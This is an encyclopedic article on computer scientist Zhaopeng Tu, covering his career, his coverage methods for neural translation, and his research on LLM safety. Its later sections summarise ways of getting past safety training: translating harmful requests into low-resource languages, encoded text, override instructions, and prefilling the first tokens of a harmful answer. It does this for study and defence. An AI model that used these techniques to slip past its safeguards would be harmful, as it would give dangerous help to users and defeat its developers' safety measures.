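# Zhaopeng Tu: from machine translation to the evaluation and safety of language models

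## Career, employers and collaborators

Zhaopeng Tu (涂兆鹏) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on natural language processing. He became known for his work on machine translation, and since 2023 he has also co-written many papers on how chatbots behave. In May 2026, his homepage listed him as Head of Digital Human Algorithms in the Hunyuan Multimodal Department of Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Hunyuan is Tencent's family of AI models. His team works on companion agents, which are AI systems meant to have a lasting personal relationship with a user.

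Many descriptions of Tu still give his title as principal researcher at Tencent AI Lab. That title comes from an older version of his biography and was out of date by May 2025. Tencent announced the end of the lab in March 2026.

Statistical machine translation, the dominant method when Tu began publishing in 2010, counts how words, phrases and grammatical patterns correspond in a large collection of translated texts, then searches for the most probable translation of a new sentence. Neural machine translation (NMT) replaced the phrase tables and rules built from those counts with one neural network that learns from pairs of sentences. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. Safety training is further training that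 teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The corresponding author of a paper is the person readers should contact about it, often a senior researcher who supervised the work.

### Before Tencent

Neither version of Tu's biography mentions a degree, a university or an employer before Tencent. He reportedly earned his doctorate at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, then spent time at the University of California, Davis, and then worked at Noah's Ark Lab, a research laboratory of the telecommunications company Huawei. His publication list is consistent with all three steps but doesn't prove any of them, since researchers at different institutions often write papers together.

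Tu's publication list, which accompanies the older biography, has about 130 papers. The earliest eight, from 2010 to 2013, are mostly about statistical translation, and Qun Liu and Shouxun Lin are both co-authors on six of them. The first, "Dependency Forest for Statistical Machine Translation" (2010), addresses a practical weakness of systems that parsed a sentence's grammar before translating it, which was that a wrong parse caused problems in every later step. A forest stores many candidate parses compactly, so the translation rules need not depend on a single parse. Two more papers, from 2011 and 2012, apply a similar idea to word alignment, the step that matches source words to target words.

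The main evidence for Tu's Beijing doctorate is his connection to Liu. Liu's curriculum vitae lists a post at the Institute of Computing Technology from 1992 to 2018, part-time from July 2012, when he became a full professor at Dublin City University. He therefore held a post at the institute throughout the years of these early papers, but the CV does not list Tu as a student, so the degree remains unconfirmed. Liu is now a chief scientist at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, but he joined only in July 2018, so his earlier papers with Tu are not evidence that Tu worked there.

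Around 2014 Tu turned to software. "On the Localness of Software" (2014), written with Zhendong Su and Prem Devanbu, treats program code as a language in which a name or phrase that has just appeared in a file is likely to appear again soon. A demonstration tool from 2015 suggested code to programmers using a cache language model, a statistical model that gives extra weight to recently seen sequences. A third paper with Devanbu, published in 2016, examined whether buggy code looks statistically unusual. Devanbu and Su were both professors at Davis at the time, which is presumably why Tu's name is linked with the university. The publication list does not show whether Tu visited Davis, held a postdoctoral job there or collaborated from a distance.

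Tu later returned to the cache in his translation work. "Learning to Remember Translation History with a Continuous Cache" (2018) gives a neural translation system a store of its recent output, to keep the translation of a document consistent from one sentence to the next.

By 2015 Tu was publishing on neural methods with Hang Li and Zhengdong Lu, who both worked at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab in those years. They were also his co-authors on the 2016 paper on coverage, a running record of how much of each source word a system has already translated. That paper remains the work most closely associated with him. Of the three unconfirmed steps, the Huawei job has the most evidence. Li co-wrote about ten papers with Tu over three years, several with Tu as first author, which suggests a shared workplace rather than an occasional joint project, though this is inferred only from the names on the papers.

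Yang Liu was Tu's co-author through nearly all of these stages, on "Dependency Forest" in 2010, the coverage paper in 2016 and a translation paper in 2022.

### Tencent AI Lab

Li's name does not appear in the list after 2017, and Shuming Shi's appears often from 2018. This suggests that Tu moved to Tencent in about 2017, although neither biography gives a starting date. In the older biography, Tu called himself a principal researcher at Tencent AI Lab, working on neural machine translation and large language models. He also listed service as an associate editor of the journal *Neurocomputing* and as an area chair or senior committee member for several of the field's main conferences.

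His role on papers changed at the same time. Tu is first author on twelve entries in the list, the last two from 2018. The list marks him as corresponding author on thirty, the earliest from 2017 and nine from 2019 alone. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the experiments and much of the writing, so the main credit for papers bearing Tu's name after 2018 often belongs to someone else. For example, Wenxuan Wang and Youliang Yuan are first authors on the two 2024 papers on safety training that later made Tu known outside translation, and the list does not mark him as corresponding author on either.

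The best evidence of who Tu's colleagues at the lab were is a set of papers on translation systems that Tencent entered in the contests of WMT, the annual machine translation conference. The *Zhaopeng Tu* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists seven such papers between 2020 and 2022 with Tencent in the title. They cover news, biomedical text, online chat, African languages and languages with little training data. Shi is an author of all seven, Xing Wang of six and Longyue Wang of four. Wenxiang Jiao is the lead author of the one on African languages. Shi, Xing Wang and Longyue Wang also co-wrote a 2021 paper with Tu on TranSmart, a system in which a human translator and the software work on a text together.

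Two of these partnerships began before Tu's papers with Shi. Xing Wang was first author of a 2017 paper with Tu, Li and Lu that uses suggestions from a statistical system to guide a neural one. It was an attempt to keep the strengths of the statistical method while the field was abandoning it. Tu's work with Longyue Wang dates from 2016 and is mainly about pronouns that Chinese speakers often leave out but English requires. "Ate already" may be a complete Chinese sentence, and a system translating it has to work out who ate. Tu's list has nine papers on the problem, all with Longyue Wang, from a first method in 2016 through neural models in 2018 and 2019 to a test set in 2022 and a survey in 2023. Qun Liu also worked on the early papers, as did Andy Way, another Dublin professor, on most of them, so this research connects Tu's first collaborators with his Tencent ones.

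Tu's other lasting connection is with Michael Lyu, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Lyu is a co-author of seventeen entries in the list, beginning in 2018 with a paper on how the parallel attention components of a translation network can avoid learning the same thing. Early papers from this collaboration are closely related to translation and cover topics such as which training examples a network fails to learn from and what its individual components contribute. Jiao joined in 2020 as first author of a paper with Lyu and Tu, two years before he led the Tencent system for African languages. Wenxuan Wang and Jen-tse Huang, both frequent co-authors of Lyu's, also worked on that system. The publication lists show that this group wrote papers with Lyu but not whether he supervised them, although people commonly describe them as his students.

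The group mattered most when Tu's research moved from translation to the behaviour of language models, because the change came through people he already worked with. In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jiao, Wenxuan Wang, Huang, Xing Wang and Tu posted "Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?" By the end of that year, members of the group had moved on to questions that had little to do with translation quality. Wenxuan Wang led papers on whether safety training holds across languages and whether models favour the culture of English speakers, and Huang led papers that gave models psychological questionnaires. Lyu and Tu co-authored all of these papers. Experience with many languages was a natural starting point for asking what English-centred training had missed.

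Tu had other university partners in the same years. Zhiwei He and Rui Wang worked with him on the 2022 system for languages with little data, a joint entry by Tencent AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Cunxiao Du and Jing Jiang wrote several papers with him on non-autoregressive translation, in which a network produces all the words of a sentence at once instead of one by one. This is much faster but makes word order and repetition harder to control.

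### The digital human team and the reorganisations of 2026

The affiliations listed on two 2025 papers indicate that Tu left the AI Lab well before the lab ended. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), published in May, describes a test of how well chatbots respond to a person's feelings. Its thirteen authors share the affiliation "Hunyuan AI Digital Human, Tencent", and Tu is one of its two corresponding authors. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), published two months later, gives the same affiliation and also lists Tu as a contact.

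The earliest date for Tu's move is less certain. His older biography, which gives his AI Lab title, appears above a list that already includes papers accepted in autumn 2024 for that December's NeurIPS conference. If he kept the biography as current as the list, he changed teams between late 2024 and May 2025. But people often update a publication list without updating the biography, so he may have moved earlier.

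Fanghua Ye, who led a 2024 paper with Tu on measuring how uncertain language models are, co-wrote both digital human papers, the second with He. Tu's emphasis had shifted by May 2026, when his homepage listed his selected publications under five headings, with agents at the top and neural machine translation at the bottom. He described his team's ideal there as "enduring companionship, empathetic understanding".

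Tencent set up the AI Lab in 2016 and disbanded it about ten months after the first of those affiliation lines. Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that an internal notice of 20 March 2026 closed the lab and kept only its centre for collaboration between industry and universities. Some of the staff were to join the Hunyuan language model team under Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Tu had already left, so the closure cannot explain his move. The dates give no evidence that he left in anticipation of changes at the lab, though he may have.

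Under the March notice, the head of Tu's department reported to Lu Shan, the president of Tencent's Technology and Engineering Group, rather than to Yao. The department, which works with images, video and sound as well as text, was still separate from the language model team in May, when Tu's page listed the Hunyuan Multimodal Department.

Tencent ended the separation within months. On 23 July 2026, it merged the two departments into a single foundation model department under Yao, according to Caixin's *腾讯合并混元多模态和大语言模型部门 姚顺雨带队* (2026). The company said it wanted closer coordination and better models across all media. Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026) dates the announcement a day later and cites a source who expected the role of Bo Liefeng, the multimodal department's former head, to change. It also lists the unit's weaknesses in video and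 image generation: Tencent had released no new multimodal model since the previous November, and its video model could not produce matching sound or synchronise lips with speech. By 9 September, Tian Yonglong, a former OpenAI researcher, was head of Hunyuan multimodal and reported to Yao, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯混元团队更迭* (2026).

Neither Yicai Global's account nor the announcement of Tian's appointment mentions Tu. Tian's title implies that multimodal work kept its own leader inside the merged department, so a digital human team could have continued there largely unchanged, or Tencent could have moved it elsewhere. Tu's position since July is unknown. His last confirmed title, from May 2026, was in one of the departments that Tencent has since merged.

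## Coverage: keeping track of what has been translated

The neural translation systems of 2015 produced fluent sentences, but they often repeated part of the source text or left part of it out. In his best-known work, Tu blamed both faults on attention, the component that connects each output word to the source sentence. Statistical systems already kept a record of which words they had translated, and Tu proposed a neural version of it.

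### Attention without a record

A network of this kind has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence and produces a vector (a list of numbers) $h_j$ for each source word $j$, which describes the word and its surroundings. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time and updates a vector of its own, $t_i$, at every step. Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues brought into translation, links the two. Before writing output word $i$, the network computes a score for every source word,

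$$e_{i,j} = v_a^\top \tanh(W_a t_{i-1} + U_a h_j)$$

and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(e_{i,j})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{i,k})}$$

Training sets the values in $v_a$, $W_a$ and $U_a$. The decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors, $s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} h_j$, and uses it to choose the next word. If the correct next word is "airports", most of the weight should fall on the Chinese word for airport.

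Neither formula has a term for the weights of earlier steps. The decoder's vector keeps some information about what the network has already read, but nothing marks a source word as translated. A word that received heavy attention at one step can receive it again, and the system then translates it twice (over-translation). Another word may never receive much attention, and the system leaves it out (under-translation). The decoder stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker, even if source words remain untranslated. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short Chinese sentence about the forced closure of several airports. A standard network translated *guānbì* ("close") twice and skipped *bèipò* ("be forced to").

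Phrase-based statistical systems guarded against this by keeping a list with a 0 for each untranslated source word and a 1 for each translated one. For a four-word sentence, the list began as 0, 0, 0, 0 and became 0, 1, 1, 0 after the system translated the two middle words. The system could not translate those words again, and it finished only when the list was 1, 1, 1, 1. Tu, whose affiliation on the paper is Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Hong Kong, set out with his co-authors to give neural networks an equivalent.

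### The coverage vector

A list of zeros and ones doesn't suit a neural network, because attention spreads every output word over the whole source sentence. The record therefore has to be a matter of degree. In the design of Tu and colleagues, each source word has a coverage vector $C_{i,j}$, which can be as small as a single number. It starts at zero, and the network updates it after every output word:

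$$C_{i,j} = g_{update}(C_{i-1,j}, \alpha_{i,j}, \Phi(h_j), \Psi)$$

The new value depends on the old one, on the attention the word has just received, on a feature $\Phi$ of the word itself, and on any other inputs $\Psi$ that the designer chooses. Coverage then enters the attention score as one more term:

$$e_{i,j} = v_a^\top \tanh(W_a t_{i-1} + U_a h_j + V_a C_{i-1,j})$$

The network can still attend to a word it has already covered. It learns $V_a$ along with its other weights, and it learns to avoid covered words only to the extent that doing so makes the correct translations in the training data more probable. Because the attention weights must add up to 1, lowering the weight on a covered word raises the total weight on the rest of the sentence.

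The simpler of the paper's two versions adds up the attention each word has received and divides it by the word's fertility, $\Phi_j$, the number of output words it needs:

$$C_{i,j} = \frac{\alpha_{1,j} + \alpha_{2,j} + \dots + \alpha_{i,j}}{\Phi_j}$$

Fertility comes from the word-based statistical models of the early 1990s. Ideally it would equal the total attention a word has received by the end of the translation, but the system can't know that total in advance. It predicts fertility from the word's vector instead:

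$$\Phi_j = N \cdot \sigma(U_f h_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ produces a number between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the largest number of output words that one source word may need. Tu and colleagues set $N$ to 2.

Suppose a system has written three words of a translation, and the attention on a three-word source sentence was as follows.

| | Source word 1 | Source word 2 | Source word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
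| Output word 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output word 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Output word 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total attention | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Fertility | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The totals make the first word look over-translated and the third under-translated. But if the first word needs two output words, its coverage is only 0.8, so it no longer looks over-translated. The third word's coverage is still 0.4, so the next step should favour it. If the third word were a grammatical particle with little to translate, a predicted fertility of 0.4 would raise its coverage to 1.0, and the next step would no longer need to favour it.

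The example is slightly inexact, because with $N = 2$ the predicted fertility can approach 2 but never reach it. This limit is a weakness of the setting, since the paper's own example word, *bèipò*, needs three English words ("were forced to"). A complete translation of it could push its coverage above 1.5 and make it look over-translated.

The other version replaces the sum with a small recurrent network, which reads the old coverage, the new attention, the source word's vector and the decoder's previous state:

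$$C_{i,j} = f(C_{i-1,j}, \alpha_{i,j}, h_j, t_{i-1})$$

In the learned version, coverage can be a vector of several numbers, and a gate controls how much of the previous coverage each update keeps. This version is more flexible, but its numbers no longer have a plain meaning such as "80% translated".

Tu and colleagues also tried training the fertility version with an extra objective that penalised any gap between a word's predicted fertility and its total attention. Alignment improved slightly, but translation became consistently worse. Their explanation is that $h_j$ also contains information about neighbouring words, so attention to position $j$ does not measure how much of word $j$ the system has translated. The same doubt applies to coverage in general, which records the network's attention to the source words rather than the translation it produced.

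### Results on Chinese–English

Tu and his colleagues trained their systems on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs and tested them on three standard sets from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Their baselines were Moses, an open-source phrase-based system, and GroundHog, an implementation of Bahdanau's attention network. They then added coverage to GroundHog.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its sequences of one to four words also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. They also used alignment error rate, which compares the word links implied by attention with links that people drew by hand for 900 sentence pairs. A lower rate is better.

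| System | Average BLEU | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moses | 28.41 | – |
| GroundHog | 28.32 | 54.67 |
| + summed attention, no fertility | 29.42 | 53.55 |
| + summed attention with fertility | 29.86 | 52.13 |
| + learned coverage, one number, no gate | 29.12 | 54.46 |
| + learned coverage, one number, with gate | 29.59 | 53.51 |
| + learned coverage, ten numbers, with gate | 30.14 | 50.50 |

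Without coverage, the neural system was no better than the statistical one. Adding the plain sum of past attention put it a point ahead, which is good evidence that the lack of a record of what had been translated was a large part of the problem. The learned version of coverage beat the sum with fertility only when it used ten numbers per word. This added about 0.1 million parameters to a network of 84.3 million, but training slowed from 960 to 800 words a second.

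Two people also judged the translations of 200 test sentences without knowing which system had produced them. GroundHog left 25.0% of source words untranslated and over-translated 4.5%. The best coverage model reduced over-translation by two-fifths, to 2.7%, and omissions by a third, but it still left 16.7% of source words untranslated.

GroundHog did worst on long sentences, where it sometimes dropped whole clauses. It left out the end of one test sentence about a basketball player named Jordan, which says that his team won four games and lost eight while he recovered from surgery. The coverage system translated this clause as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8", which the paper counts as a repair even though the meaning is lost. Coverage can send attention to a neglected passage without making its translation correct, and the remaining alignment error of about 50% suggests that the attention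 was often in the wrong place. The experiments also tested only one pair of languages, in one direction.

### Context gates and reconstruction

Even when attention finds the right source word, the decoder may give it too little influence. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, showed this by weakening each of the decoder's inputs in turn. Halving the influence of the source made translations shorter and more fluent but less faithful. Halving the influence of the words already written made one output repeat "the export of" until it reached the length limit. A context gate sets the balance between the two inputs at each step. It computes a vector $z_i$ of numbers between 0 and 1 from the source average, the decoder's previous state and the last output word, then multiplies the source input by $z_i$ and the target input by $1 - z_i$. A word such as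 "of" after "fond" can then depend mostly on the English context, and a place name mostly on the Chinese. The gate raised GroundHog's BLEU from 28.32 to 30.61 and the coverage system's from 30.14 to 31.73. Used alone, it made alignment slightly worse, which fits the idea that it solves a different problem from coverage.

*Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2016) tests the translation as a whole by having a second network try to rebuild the source sentence from the decoder's internal vectors, on the reasoning that it will fail if content is missing. Training maximises $\log P(\mathbf{y}|\mathbf{x}) + \lambda \log R(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{s})$, the likelihood of the correct translation plus a weighted score for recovering the source. The system uses the same combination to choose among candidate translations, because likelihood alone favours short output. When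 the standard system considered 1,000 candidates at a time instead of 10, its average translation shrank from 29.9 words to 4.6 and its BLEU on the validation set fell from 35.46 to 1.38. With reconstruction, the same change raised BLEU from 36.34 to 37.77. On the test sets, reconstruction improved a stronger baseline from 30.65 to 32.94, although under-translation fell only from 18.2% of source words to 16.2%. Coverage alone added 1.2 points to this baseline, compared with 1.8 on GroundHog, and the three methods together reached 34.09.

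### Later uses of coverage

Other researchers soon took up coverage in simpler forms. Google's neural translation system, which Yonghui Wu and colleagues described in 2016, left the attention formula alone and used total attention only to rank candidate translations. Its coverage penalty adds

$$\beta \sum_j \log \min\Big(\sum_i \alpha_{i,j},\, 1\Big)$$

to a candidate's score. In the worked example above, the third source word, with a total of 0.4, would lower the score by about $0.92\beta$. The first, with 1.6, would cost nothing, so this penalty acts only against omissions.

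Unlike a translation, a summary should leave out most of its source, but it should not repeat itself. In 2017 Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning fed the plain sum of past attention into a summarisation network and added a training penalty, $\sum_j \min(\alpha_{i,j}, C_{i-1,j})$, for attention that returns to covered words. They found that coverage did little without the penalty. Tu's extra objective, which had harmed translation, pushed the total attention on every word towards a particular value, whereas their penalty discouraged only overlap with past attention.

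The original coverage mechanism had no obvious place in the Transformer, the network design that became dominant in translation after 2017 and is also the basis of LLMs. A Transformer computes attention many times in parallel in each of several layers, so no single set of weights shows which source word it is translating. It also trains on all positions in a sentence at once, whereas coverage at each step depends on the attention from the step before.

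Reconstruction was easier to transfer, but later tests exposed a weakness. In *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017), a jointly trained version of the method scored 26.04 BLEU in one test, against 30.76 for the standard version. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that rebuilding the source from internal vectors can be too easy, because a network may store the source sentence there without putting it into the translation. This may explain why Tu's version did so little to reduce under-translation. The 2019 paper used Transformers and rebuilt the source from the translated words instead.

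### Omissions in LLM translation

By 2025 LLMs dominated machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside entries used them. An LLM has no separate record of what it has translated either, and it too stops when it produces an end marker.

The terms for these errors have changed. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) labels dropped content "omission" and uses "under-translation" for wording that is too vague. *M²PO* (2025) treats omission and hallucination (invented content) as the two main ways LLM translations are unfaithful, and notes that fluent language hides both.

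Omissions are now rare in ordinary text. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) used professional annotations of English–German and Japanese–Chinese translations by systems from the 2024 WMT contest. Annotators had marked omissions affecting 0.2% of characters in one pair and 1.1% in the other. Tu's 25.0% was a share of words, measured in another language pair by another procedure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide must mostly reflect real progress.

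Untranslated text becomes a problem again when LLMs translate long passages. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, gave seven open-weight LLMs a Chinese novel to translate into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They matched source sentences to translated ones and counted the unmatched ones. For most models, quality dropped sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and unmatched sentences were a major cause. EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, began to summarise the text instead of translating it. Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly stable and improved a little up to 4,000 tokens. The study used one book and models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

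Newer models differ widely in the major errors they make. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines translations of Pali Buddhist texts by Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In the outputs classed as high-drift, the most common major error was omission or truncation, with 52 cases, nearly all of them by Grok. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind in that group. These counts come from a selected set of problem cases, so they do not give an overall omission rate.

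The usual remedy is to translate the document in parts. The survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025) describes systems that translate sentence by sentence so that none is skipped, and use summaries or stored context to keep the translation coherent. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025), the model's translations of the ten longest documents were clearly shorter than the human ones when it translated each document in one go. Translating them piece by piece over several conversation turns reduced the gap. Dividing the document restores the old statistical checklist at the level of sentences, but it can't prevent omissions within a sentence.

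The omissions that remain are hard to find. When Wang and colleagues deleted one or two sentences from translations, MetricX-24, a leading automatic quality measure, was not very sensitive to the loss. Wastl and colleagues therefore test for omissions directly, a task they call translation coverage evaluation. Their method compares each source word with every word of the finished translation and flags the source word if even its closest match is poor. Restricting the search to plausible regions of the document raised the chance that an omitted word scores as more suspicious than a correctly translated one from 83% to 87% for English–German, and from 73% to 79% for Japanese–Chinese. Unlike Tu's coverage vector, this check uses the words of the translation, so a network can't pass it merely by attending to the right part of the source.

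## Whether safety training carries over to other languages and later parts of an answer

Tu and his colleagues began testing LLMs on translation, the task they knew best. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with Google Translate, DeepL and Tencent's TranSmart in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*. They asked ChatGPT to suggest translation prompts, reduced the suggestions to three, and kept the one that scored best on Chinese-to-English translation. At first they could use ChatGPT only through its web page, which was slow, so they tested 50 random sentences from each test set.

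ChatGPT came close to Google when translating German into English, with a BLEU score of 43.7 against 45.0. It scored 24.9 against Google's 46.0 when translating English into Romanian, a language with much less training data. It did better on distant language pairs when prompted to translate into English first and then into the target language. This "pivot prompting" raised its Romanian–Chinese score from 27.5 to 34.2.

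In March 2023 the team added GPT-4. Three annotators who didn't know which system had produced each translation ranked GPT-4 first or joint first on 32 of 50 Chinese–English sentences. They found five cases of under-translation and one of over-translation in its output, compared with nine and six in Google's. Google still scored higher on BLEU, 31.7 to 28.5, possibly because GPT-4 used different words from the reference translations. Fifty sentences are too few to settle a close comparison. *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (2025), a later test on Japanese and English, found ChatGPT competitive with two commercial systems. It also found GPT-3.5 more accurate and GPT-4 more fluent.

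If developers do most of their safety training in English, a model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Bengali. More generally, safety training may not hold for inputs unlike those the developers used. Tu co-wrote papers on several versions of this problem. One, "GPT-4 is too Smart to be Safe" (2024), found that safety training in ordinary language did not reliably carry over to encoded text.

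### Safety in ten languages

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, a test set they describe as the first multilingual safety benchmark for LLMs. Thirteen of its 14 categories come from an existing Chinese benchmark. Seven of these cover ordinary safety topics, such as insults, crime, privacy and mental health, and six cover ways of manipulating a model, such as adding an instruction that overrides the original question. The last category, from an English dataset, tests common sense about physical danger, such as whether a model can tell that antifreeze is a bad way to keep warm.

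The set has 200 examples in each category, for a total of 2,800 prompts per language. The ten languages are English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese and German. The team removed examples tied to Chinese culture and ran the rest through Google Translate. Professional translators then proofread the results twice, changing 15.5% of them in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They also adjusted sentences that did not express the intended harm in the target culture.

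The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the four models the team tested. The average covers every language the model supported except English.

| Model | English | Chinese | Bengali | Non-English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.0 | 8.1 | 37.4 | 15.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 14.6 | 26.5 | – | 23.6 |
| Vicuna | 6.0 | 10.6 | 81.6 | 33.4 |

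All four models were safer in English than in any other language. The worst results were mostly in languages that make up very little of the training text. Bengali, for example, accounted for less than 0.01% of the text used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

ChatGPT graded most of the answers, including its own, after Google Translate translated them into English. Human annotators agreed with 88.5% of a sample of its grades. In a larger check, people labelled 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat in eight languages. They judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, compared with between 5.8% and 10.6% in the other languages, so the gap was not just an error of the automatic grader.

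The cause of the gap is less certain, but weaker ability in some languages may explain part of it. ChatGPT did worst on common sense about physical danger, where a wrong answer may come from a lack of knowledge in that language rather than a failure to refuse.

The team's remedy, which resembles pivot prompting, was to tell ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language, so that its English safety training could take effect first. In tests in four languages on three of the hardest categories, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. Russian improved most, from 13.0% to 2.7%, while Japanese improved only from 23.7% to 20.3%. Wang and colleagues did not consider the prompt a sufficient solution.

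### The language gap in 2026

Those models are now obsolete, and by 2026 models were no longer always safer in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five companies in 61 configurations, which differed mainly in how much randomness they allowed in the answers. They used 315 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, and collected ten answers to each.

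A simple count of unsafe answers can't separate a weak model from a difficult language or a badly translated prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Their formula for the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

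Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The term $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, and $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

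Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. They included all 16 configurations of Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's xAI, and all four of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of this gap, since a check found it in only 2.2% of Grok's answers. GPT models often followed the older pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

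The researchers also ran a sample of XSafety on 53 configurations. Again, 22 were least safe in English, so the reversal is not limited to one set of prompts. This time, eight of the 22 were GPT configurations.

Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, still had problems that don't show in the overall rates. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts analysed were harder to handle safely than in English, even after allowing for the general effect of the language. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Translation errors caused some extreme cases, including a prompt about hot-wiring a car that became one about warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these prompt-specific gaps.

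*ROK-FORTRESS*, a study from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), tested the effects of language and setting separately. The team wrote harmful requests about national security and crime in English and Korean. Where a request depended on local details, they made versions set in the United States and in South Korea. Models generally gave less harmful output in Korean than in English.

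The researchers then removed the manipulative framing and left only the plain request. The safety advantage in Korean shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Models had therefore seemed safer in Korean partly because the framing worked less well outside English. Any benchmark that translates English attacks may overstate safety in other languages for the same reason.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, still concludes that models are more vulnerable in low-resource languages. Its most striking figures come from GPT-4 in 2023, but it also cites a 2026 study of 12 Indian languages that found models were less safe in languages with less training text. Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that whether models are more or less safe in low-resource languages now depends on the model, the language and the kind of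 request.

Measuring safety across languages more accurately will require better data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold up when individual languages were checked.

Two other studies examined models' internal activity to find the cause. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), this activity differs between harmful and harmless requests even in lower-resource languages, but the signal does not reliably lead to a refusal. Adjusting the link between the signal and refusal improved safety without retraining. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that requests in such languages connect only weakly with the internal patterns associated with safety in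 English, though its evidence is correlational. The findings are compatible if safety training in English taught models to act on signs of harm mainly when those signs appear in English.

*Soteria* (2025) adjusts the parts of a network most involved in particular languages. This reduced unsafe answers on the XSafety benchmark in high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

### Refusing partway through an answer

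Safety training can also fail to carry over from the beginning of an answer to the rest of it. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, traced this to the examples that developers use for safety training. A typical example pairs a harmful question with an immediate refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot". The model learns to refuse in the first few words or not at all, a tendency the paper calls refusal position bias. Under six kinds of attack, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with extensive safety training, produced 441 refusals within the first five tokens of an answer and only two later.

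Because of this bias, a model must decide whether to refuse from the question alone, although the harm may become clear only as the answer develops. The model also has not been trained to stop once it has begun a harmful answer.

Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University and his colleagues reached a similar diagnosis independently. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Their explanation starts from the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a question $q$:

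$$P(h \mid q) = P(h_1 \mid q) \times P(h_{>1} \mid q, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first probability. The model then appears safe, but it will continue a harmful answer if something gets it past the first token.

Qi and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-2-7B with and without safety training. The version without it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests, but only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version gave almost no harmful answers under normal conditions, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

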